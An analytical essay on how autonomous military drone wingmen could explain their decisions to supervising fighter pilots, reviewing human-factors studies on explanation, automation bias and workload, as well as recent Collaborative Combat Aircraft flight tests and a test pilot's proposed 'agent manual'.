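*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) reports what German Air Force pilots thought of a mock-up. The pilots found the icons and bars sensible but the information about risk too detailed. They disliked a text-based schedule of the drones' tasks and wanted something more like a map. To keep their own workload down, they wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible. They also wanted a quick way to set limits, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance.

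When the pilots changed a plan themselves, they wanted to adjust its priorities or level of risk. Leaving a search to help a teammate is awkward because it is both a movement they would let the aircraft handle and a change of priorities they would want to control. One solution might be to set a limit beforehand, such as "leave the search only if a teammate is under attack".

Ernst and colleagues cite simulator studies in which airline and drone pilots accurately identified faults using earlier displays of this kind. Fighter pilots have only commented on the new display, and a simulator test is still to come. Their comments are useful for deciding what to change, but they cannot show whether a pilot would notice a red icon during a fight.

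### Explanations from several drones at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested what viewers understood from a prototype. Their system, DroneResponse, coordinates small drones that search for people in emergencies.

In one example, a drone flies into mist during a search. Its software recognises the mist in the camera picture and makes the drone fly lower and slower so that the camera can still detect people. A box in the drone's colour then appears on the operator's screen. It shows that the drone is flying lower and slower because of mist, along with the planned changes in speed and height. The operator can acknowledge, adjust or suspend the change.

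Agrawal and Cleland-Huang built on an earlier design session with future users. They showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a class on drone software and asked for suggestions. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or verify them all.

The researchers then moved the event and the drone's response into a short label next to the drone on the map. They added camera frames to the larger box so that the operator could check the drone's claim without looking elsewhere. This box now appeared only when the software's confidence was below a set level. Otherwise, a coloured border around the information panel showed that the drone was acting autonomously. If a drone needed someone to take control, an icon blinked.

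To test the new version, the researchers made five videos of about 90 seconds each. They recruited online workers with no drone experience, showed each worker one video, and analysed answers from 78 of them. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots and developers, watched all five. After a drone gave an explanation, the researchers froze the video and asked viewers what was happening. The scores below are for the online workers.

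| Video | What the drones reported | Accurate? | Correct answers about the mission | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | Mist and a person, briefly | Only the person | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4 | Mist and a person, in detail | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a new route | Yes | 49% | 74 |

Videos 3 and 4 allow the best comparison of short and detailed explanations. Of the viewers who saw short explanations, 64% were aware of both events and understood the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Only 25% of those who saw the detailed version noticed that one drone had switched from searching to tracking a person. Because this was a change of task, it is the part most like a wingman's departure.

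Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations should contain only what the operator needs for an immediate decision. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each video had about 16 viewers on average, so the gap between 64% and 48% amounts to two or three people. With groups this small, a gap at least as large would occur by chance more than a third of the time even if detail made no difference. The complaints are more convincing because both groups described the same problem. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and one experienced participant had time to read about only one drone.

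Viewers correctly reported about four details on average, regardless of how many events occurred. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore suggest limiting an explanation to four pieces of information. A wingman could report its new task, the reason for it, its expected return and the state of the old task. The limit is only a rough guide because it comes from written answers about short videos.

### When a drone was wrong

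Viewers did worst when a single drone reported a person who was not there. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted this report. In the third video, only two of the seven noticed that the reported mist did not exist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, a form of overreliance. But every video included an explanation, so they could not tell whether people would have been less accepting without one.

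Many viewers may have wanted to check but been unable to. Of those who watched the video with the nonexistent person, 81% looked at the camera picture or mentioned wanting to. This video prompted 10 of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the picture. A pilot likewise needs evidence she can read quickly, such as the teammate's own status report.

When two drones reported at once, only about 20% of the online workers said they had looked at both camera pictures. A pilot supervising several wingmen might similarly check one departure and accept another without checking it.

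The prototype's rule for showing details can also hide evidence when the software is wrong. In the third video, the software was highly confident about the nonexistent mist, so it displayed only the short explanation. A wingman that followed the same rule would omit its evidence whenever it was confident but wrong. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to actions that could endanger the mission. That would help here, because leaving a search has serious consequences even when the software is certain.

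### NASA's ground stations

NASA developed its features for teamwork between people and automation while studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot and help from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how early experiments shaped the design. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew some flights together and others in separate rooms. When they were apart, pilots seemed less sure who was flying and whether the other had finished a task. A supervisor is always physically separated from her wingman, so she may have similar doubts even when the wingman works perfectly.

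In a later experiment, software recommended airports for aircraft that had to divert. One participant could not tell whether the software prioritized weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgment. NASA responded by making the reasoning visible and letting operators change it.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues compared ground stations with and without three added features. A table showed the factors behind each recommendation and how heavily the software had weighted them, in familiar units such as nautical miles. Operators could change the weights and request a new recommendation, which made communication two-way. They could also call up one of 13 "plays", ready-made procedures that divided the work between the operator and the software.

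In a medical emergency, for example, the software recommended Cheyenne, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only 3 nautical miles from the airport. An operator who thought arrival time mattered more could give it more weight and see whether the ranking changed. A pilot could use the same feature to give more weight to searching the valley and see whether her wingman would then escort its teammate from a distance.

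Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft, once with the features and once without. All six preferred the station with the features. On a scale from 1 (without) to 9 (with), the average preference was 8.67 for maintaining situation awareness and 8.33 for reducing workload. Participants were significantly more confident in their own choice of airport when they had the features (7.83 compared with 6.33 out of 9, p = 0.01). Few of the other ratings they gave after each session differed significantly, and they remained reluctant to let the software make the decision.

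Both stations displayed some reasons for the recommended airport, so the study compared more information with less. Participants found spoken alerts useful, but the alerts sometimes played while they or the pilots on the radio were speaking. In a later study that Battiste and colleagues describe, 12 airline pilots used similar features on a cockpit tablet and reported that diversion decisions were easier and their workload was lower.

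Fuller explanations may also make pilots less careful. In earlier NASA tests of the same software, pilots trusted it more, agreed with it more and checked it less when it explained more.

### An assistant for wildfire drones

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a fire. In half the trials, a software assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a message whenever the score changed, and recommended what to do once it reached 50. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons.

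Performance, workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly with and without the assistant. Awareness ratings averaged 27.25 with it and 27.40 without it, and trust ratings averaged 4.55 and 4.33 out of 5.

However, the number of pilots who took action differed greatly:

| Event | Acted without the assistant | Acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| One drone's battery draining too fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
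| Worsening visibility for all four drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Every pilot faced both events in both conditions. For the battery failure, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had made no difference, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be

2 × (½)⁸ ≈ 0.008.

For the loss of visibility, the corresponding probability is 2 × (½)⁵ ≈ 0.06. This simple calculation suggests that the assistant helped, at least with the battery. Response times would not have shown this, because pilots who never acted had no response time to measure.

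The SART awareness scores illustrate the weakness of self-ratings. Without the assistant, most pilots failed to notice the battery failure, yet on average they rated their awareness as highly as they did with the assistant.

The benefit probably came mostly from the alert and the recommendation, since pilots received both without asking for reasons. Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both trials, and the tenth acted before receiving one. However, both events were real and the recommended responses were appropriate, so the study could not show whether pilots would have rejected bad advice.

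Several participants wanted to see the reasons without having to ask. This is some evidence against giving details only on request, but the participants had a low workload and time to read, and a pilot in combat may not have that time.

### What preferences can and cannot show

User comments help designers find faults they had not thought of, such as a voice that interrupts or a schedule nobody wants to read. They also indicate whether people would use a system.

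Design studies and interviews are much weaker evidence that a display improves understanding. NASA's dispatchers and pilots said they preferred the new features for situation awareness, but that was their opinion of the display, not a measure of what they understood. They also knew which station had the new features and could probably guess which one the researchers hoped they would like.

The Swedish interviewees were predicting how they would react to an aircraft they had never flown with. People can easily ask for reasons in a quiet room, but the busy US Army aviators understood events better without them. People can also undervalue a display that helps them. In the second IMPACT experiment, they made the best decisions with the display they found least usable.

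Preferences also depend on the job. The German pilots wanted less detail about risk, while several of NASA's drone pilots wanted more reasons. Each preference may suit the job, because a fighter pilot has far less time to read than a drone pilot at a ground station.

### Choosing the form of a message

A wingman that leaves the valley to cover Wingman Two could inform its pilot in several ways. The examples below are invented.

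| Form | Example | What researchers have tested | What remains design judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map symbol | A line to Wingman Two, with the unsearched part of the valley in yellow | Airline and drone pilots identified faults using similar coloured icons | Whether a fighter pilot would notice a departure this way |
| Short spoken call | "Covering Two, radar silent" | NASA participants rated spoken alerts as useful | Whether speech works better than text in a busy cockpit |
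| Text reason | "Wingman Two's radar silent for 40 seconds" | Several experiments compared displays with and without reasons; the drone videos compared short and detailed ones | How much a pilot can read while flying |
| Forecast | "Search resumes in 15 minutes" | Forecasts helped people understand the squad robot's reasons | Whether they help a pilot judge a departure |
| Replay | The wingman's decisions beside what the pilot's screen showed | None of these studies tested one | Whether it improves the next mission |

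None of these studies presented the same facts in all five forms, so ranking the forms is a matter of judgement. A map symbol can stay on the screen without interrupting the pilot, but she has to look at it. A spoken call can reach her when she is looking elsewhere, but she cannot reread it and may miss it if someone else is talking. At 150 words a minute, the four-word call in the table takes less than two seconds, while a 22-word message giving the reason, the wingman's fuel and its expected return would take about nine.

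Former F-16 pilot Heather Penney discusses a similar choice, how pilots should give commands to drones, in Defense News' *US Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (2022). She said that industry was leaning towards voice commands because tapping on a tablet diverts the pilot's attention. But software may get spoken commands wrong, especially in battle, and voice control of several drones is complicated. She expected pilots to need more than one method so that they could switch if one failed. The same reasoning applies to messages from the wingman.

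A sensible combination would be a short call, a symbol that stays on the map, and one line of text with the main reason and the expected return. The pilot could open the evidence if she had time.

### Choosing when to send it

If the wingman can wait, it should give the call before it turns, while the pilot can still easily object. The driving study that Kox and colleagues cite also favoured explaining before acting. If the wingman has to turn at once, it should give the call as it turns. It should then update its forecast as events change, because "back in 15 minutes" becomes misleading if the escort runs long.

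The wingman should also report when it resumes its search. The Swedish pilots wanted confirmation that they had taken control of the wingman before they continued the mission. A pilot whose wingman returns from an escort similarly needs to know that it is searching the valley again. None of these studies tested such a message.

A replay comes too late to help with the departure itself, but it gives the pilot time to examine reasons she could not read in flight. According to Aerospace America, US Air Force officials consider detailed reviews of flights essential to making uncrewed wingmen operational. A replay that uses maps and plain language may also suit the 14 American pilots who wanted to understand a machine's processing after they lost trust in it.

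Outcome bias could still distort the pilot's judgement if she knows how the flight ended. The replay could pause where the wingman left the valley, show only what the wingman had detected by then, and let her decide whether she would have approved. It could then show what happened next.

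## What flight tests and test pilots have shown

The US Air Force calls its autonomous wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft. By December 2026 it had ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, but neither had entered operational service. Test versions have a Y before the name. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants the aircraft to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 fighter pilots are due to be the first to command them from the air.

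Most public information about the flight tests comes from Air Force announcements and the companies that make the aircraft and software. It covers what the aircraft did but includes very little about what the supervisor understood.

### What people ordered and what the software decided

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's announcement, which compares the pilot to a quarterback who issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft. The aircraft's software worked out how to follow the directives, and the aircraft performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of wingman during the summer without controlling them.

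The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. This makes it hard to judge how much the aircraft decided for itself. The Air Force could reasonably use the term "high-level directive" for an order to patrol an area and intercept anything that enters it, which leaves many decisions to the software, or for an order to fly to a point and simulate a missile launch, which leaves very few.

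In February 2026, an operator at a ground station supervised a YFQ-42A in flight. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), the operator switched on Collins Aerospace's Sidekick autonomy software and sent the aircraft "various commands" for more than four hours. General Atomics claims that the aircraft carried out the commands with high accuracy, but gives no figures and doesn't list the commands.

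Accounts of the February 2026 tests differ on some basic facts, including whether one autonomy program had flown at all, so general claims about how well the programs flew deserve some caution. Airforce Technology, quoting Collins, describes the YFQ-42A flight as pairing crewed and uncrewed aircraft, while General Atomics mentions only the operator on the ground. On 12 February, the U.S. Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) that a second software company, Shield AI, had started flight testing with the YFQ-44. A day later, Shield AI said it expected to start "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. By 25 February, an Air Force official had said that the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy programs, as the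 same magazine reported in *Coming Soon*.

Other trials used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet, as a stand-in. Airforce Technology reported in June 2026 that a pilot sitting in an F-35 on the ground had used a tablet to command an MQ-20 during a three-and-a-half-hour flight. Much of the account comes from Autonodyne, which makes the tablet's software. The trial tested whether orders could get from the cockpit to the aircraft, but because the F-35 was parked, it could not test whether a pilot can supervise a wingman while flying.

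An F-22 pilot has also commanded an MQ-20 from the air. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone* reports that the drone's tasks included flying to set points, patrolling an area and engaging an airborne threat.

| Trial | Supervisor | Orders | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A, February 2026 | Operator on the ground | "Various commands" | Makers |
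| MQ-20 with F-22, announced February 2026 | Pilot in flight | Set points, patrol, threat engagement | Maker and trade press |
| MQ-20 with F-35, reported June 2026 | Pilot in a parked fighter | Tactical commands by tablet | Mostly a maker |
| YFQ-44A with F-22, October 2026 | Pilot in flight | High-level tactical directives | Air Force |

None of these accounts reports measuring the supervisor's situation awareness or comparing explanations, and none describes an aircraft that left its task to help a teammate. The Air Force may have collected data on what pilots understood without publishing it. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports only that data from the October flight will inform software integration, further testing and future concepts.

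Testers can't pause a flight to question the pilot, but they could have a controller ask by radio what the wingman is doing and why, then compare the answers with the software's log. A dozen such questions over a few flights would be a small sample, but it would be better evidence of the pilot's understanding than another report that the aircraft followed its orders.

### A turn that the test team did not want

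Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A. His *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) is a first-hand account of supervising one and gives his own views. He writes that switching from flying an aircraft to supervising an agent is like becoming a dog handler.

Search describes the first live flight of one of these aircraft with the programme's shared autonomy software. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside an area marked on a map, and choose which way to turn to stay within it. This would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. When the aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn", he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance that another unexpected turn would cause a mid-air collision.

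Search does not explain why the aircraft turned or describe what his display showed. He could respond safely without knowing the reason, because the team had already agreed what to do and had an expert on call. That approach works well in a test, where abandoning the task does little harm. If a wingman in combat turns to cover a teammate, a pilot who orders it back to its old heading may leave the teammate exposed.

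Search mainly argues that operators should expect surprises from an agent and judge each one on its merits, because an agent's behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". By contrast, crews of traditional aircraft usually assume that a surprise is a malfunction, and either fix it or fall back on prioritised limits, while an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed set of approved actions.

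He gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would make a small change to the route. An agent has many more options, and might cut across the area to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. That might be an improvement if the supervisor wants to search as much ground as possible, but a serious mistake if she wants the aircraft to guard the edge.

This standard is more demanding than the one airline pilots had to meet in earlier studies of automation surprise. Those pilots mostly needed to work out which mode their aircraft was in, while Search's operators would also have to decide whether the agent's solution was better than their own.

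However, his article does not include a real flight in which a surprising action turned out to be right. The turn he describes was a bad one, and the patrol is hypothetical. The claim that agents will often surprise their supervisors for good reasons is plausible, and the Tactical Battle Manager won more simulated fights when it could react to discrepancies. But the public record of flight tests neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

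On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flights the following month.

An explanation of the wingman's decisions may not reveal a fault in its autopilot. The autopilot keeps the aircraft flying, while separate mission software chooses what it should do. The mission software might correctly report "turning to cover Two" without any information about an autopilot error. A pilot would need a separate warning about the aircraft's condition, since a sound reason for turning does not mean that the aircraft can turn safely.

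### A manual for supervising agents

Search proposes that the Air Force write an "agent manual" on how to supervise autonomous software, whichever aircraft it flies. The service already has manuals for flight testing and for moving patients by air that apply to many types of aircraft. Air Combat Command, where Search works, has drafted three volumes on operating the new wingmen. Search has reviewed them and says no existing guidance teaches operators to tell whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken".

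He rejects three alternatives. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the aircraft in combat, but he thinks the people who fight with the aircraft should decide what is valuable. Each aircraft's manual could warn pilots to expect the unexpected, but that warning is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, but that document is too general to set limits for each part of a system. The Air Force could also update a shared manual faster, because it would not have to rewrite every aircraft's manual after a software update.

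The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent. A pilot with 20 years of experience supporting ground troops might struggle to switch to stealth bombing, but an agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a bombing mission more easily than to the same support mission in an area of a different shape. The manual would therefore cover tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon's release. Operators would compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training.

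It would also express risk as a probability. Search suggests using simulators to produce a "heatmap" of how reliably an agent performs each task. Suppose an agent flies 300 simulated patrols without a wrong turn. A common statistical approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit of its error rate at

3 / 300 = 1%,

with 95% confidence. That limit holds only for patrols like the simulated ones, and for the version of the software that flew them. Search makes the same point more vividly, noting that an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data could still fail because of a bug in its latest update. He adds that operators should consider whether the sensors will work as well in combat as they did in training.

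Finally, the manual would account for how much attention the supervisor can spare. Search, who is often asked how many drones he can fly at once, says one if he is landing it with a joystick and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot rushing to intercept an enemy might manage one instruction every five minutes.

Suppose an escort mission produces a question for the supervisor every two minutes. Over ten minutes, the wingman would need five answers, but the fighter pilot could give only two. An operator aboard a tanker might be able to give all five. Under Search's proposal, the manual would rate the same mission as harder for the wingman when the fighter pilot supervises it, because the wingman would have to settle more questions alone.

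### Training and agreed limits

A large advantage of training and agreed limits over an explanation in flight is that the pilot can learn them when she has time. They also work when the radio link fails and the wingman can't send a message. If the briefing established that a wingman may leave its search only when a teammate is under attack, the pilot already knows a likely reason when it leaves. She can overrule any departure that clearly breaks the rule without understanding the wingman's reasoning.

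Officials have mostly emphasised preparation through training and exercises. In July 2026, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said that operators have to build a basis for trust over time through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In September, Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. The U.S. Air Force has already held exercises with the YFQ-44A in which operators worked out tactics and procedures early in the programme.

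A strict limit also removes some of the reason for having an autonomous wingman. Under the rule above, the aircraft could not help a teammate whose radar had failed but who had not yet been attacked. Search argues that if the Air Force won't let these aircraft improvise, it should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead.

A manual can describe what aircraft of this type usually do, but it can't explain why this one turned now. Even a simple limit depends on the wingman's assessment, because an agent that wrongly identifies its teammate as under attack will leave its search while following the rule exactly.

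An invented example shows how general guidance and evidence about a particular departure can work together. Suppose the manual puts the share of support departures that are sound at 90% in conditions the agent has practised and 60% in unfamiliar ones. When the wingman leaves to cover Wingman Two, the pilot's display also shows Wingman Two's latest status report. The report confirms a radar failure in 95% of sound departures and 20% of unsound ones. Otherwise, it reads "radar off, as planned". Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities that the departure is sound:

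| Conditions | From the manual alone | Report confirms the failure | Report reads "radar off, as planned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 90% | 98% | 36% |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 88% | 9% |

A pilot who relied on the manual alone would probably accept every departure in practised conditions, including the one in ten that was unsound. The status report helps her identify the unsound departures, but the manual still matters because the chance of error after the same confirmation is 2% in practised conditions and 12% in unfamiliar ones.

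Pilots who see an agent succeed in one training exercise after another may stop checking it, as people tend to do with reliable automation. Exercises in which the agent makes a faulty departure and gives a convincing reason for it would let pilots practice rejecting one.

### What the F-16's ground-collision system shows about trust

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) temporarily takes control from the pilot when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and performs an automatic recovery. The U.S. Air Force added it to the fleet in September 2014, according to its *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The system protects pilots who have become disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration, so they may be unable to read an explanation when it acts.

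In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied what made test pilots trust the system. The pilots needed it not to activate when there was no danger. They also wanted its recovery manoeuvre to resemble what they would have done, and they wanted training that assessed and demonstrated its reliability. In a case study of the system's development, Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) credit its success partly to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots. They conclude that the way the team designed and tested the system encouraged calibrated trust.

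Operational F-16 pilots also generally received Auto-GCAS well, according to interviews that Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) conducted during the first year of a field study and reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The interviews covered the system's transparency, its cockpit interface, and the stories pilots told each other about it, among other things. In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found a strong relationship between how useful pilots thought the system was and how they used it, but only a medium-sized relationship between ease of use and perceived usefulness.

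This is good evidence that fighter pilots will accept software that takes control without asking, if it rarely does so needlessly and behaves as they would. It is much weaker evidence about whether they understand such software as it acts, because it comes from interviews, a case study and a survey. It also does not show what difference another display would have made.

Auto-GCAS is also far easier to understand than a wingman. It has a single purpose, so a pilot who knows it has acted also knows why. She can feel the aircraft pull up, which is a stronger cue than a symbol turning on a map, and afterwards she can see how close the ground was. A wingman's turn has several possible causes, and she may not see the event that prompted it.

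Needless departures are also harder to define. An aircraft on course to hit the ground clearly needs to pull up. But whether a wingman should leave a valley half searched to escort a teammate depends on how much the search matters, and two competent pilots might disagree.

### A warning about cognitive load

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military training and simulation that operators already face a mental load that overwhelms them in real time. Trevithick reports his warning that once the Air Force connects all its sensors and aircraft, "we risk drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants pilots' decisions about uncrewed aircraft to be largely intuitive.

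He offered no measurements, so this is a senior official's judgement and not a test result. It is still some evidence, because his office has a strong incentive to present the programme favourably. It also fits the experiment in which US Army aviators understood events better when the display hid the automation's reasons.

Cropsey compared the ideal display to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. The comparison works well for giving orders but less well for a departure, because a phone mostly responds to its owner's taps, while a wingman may act without any input from the pilot. If designers simplify the display by removing the reason for the turn, the pilot will have to work it out herself.

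The more wingmen a pilot supervises, the less each one can report. The Air Force has not settled on a number, and Trevithick notes past proposals of between three and eight. The table assumes that each wingman changes its goal every two minutes and reports the change aloud at 150 words a minute, using the two message lengths from the earlier example.

| Wingmen | Four-word call | 22-word message |
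|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% of the pilot's time | 22% |
| 8 | 11% | 59% |

Goals may change less often than this on a quiet patrol and more often in a fight. At this rate, though, if eight wingmen sent full messages, the pilot would spend more than half her time listening, before checking any of the reasons or answering anyone else on the radio. Short calls would free most of that time, but she would then need to know which of the eight departures to examine more closely.
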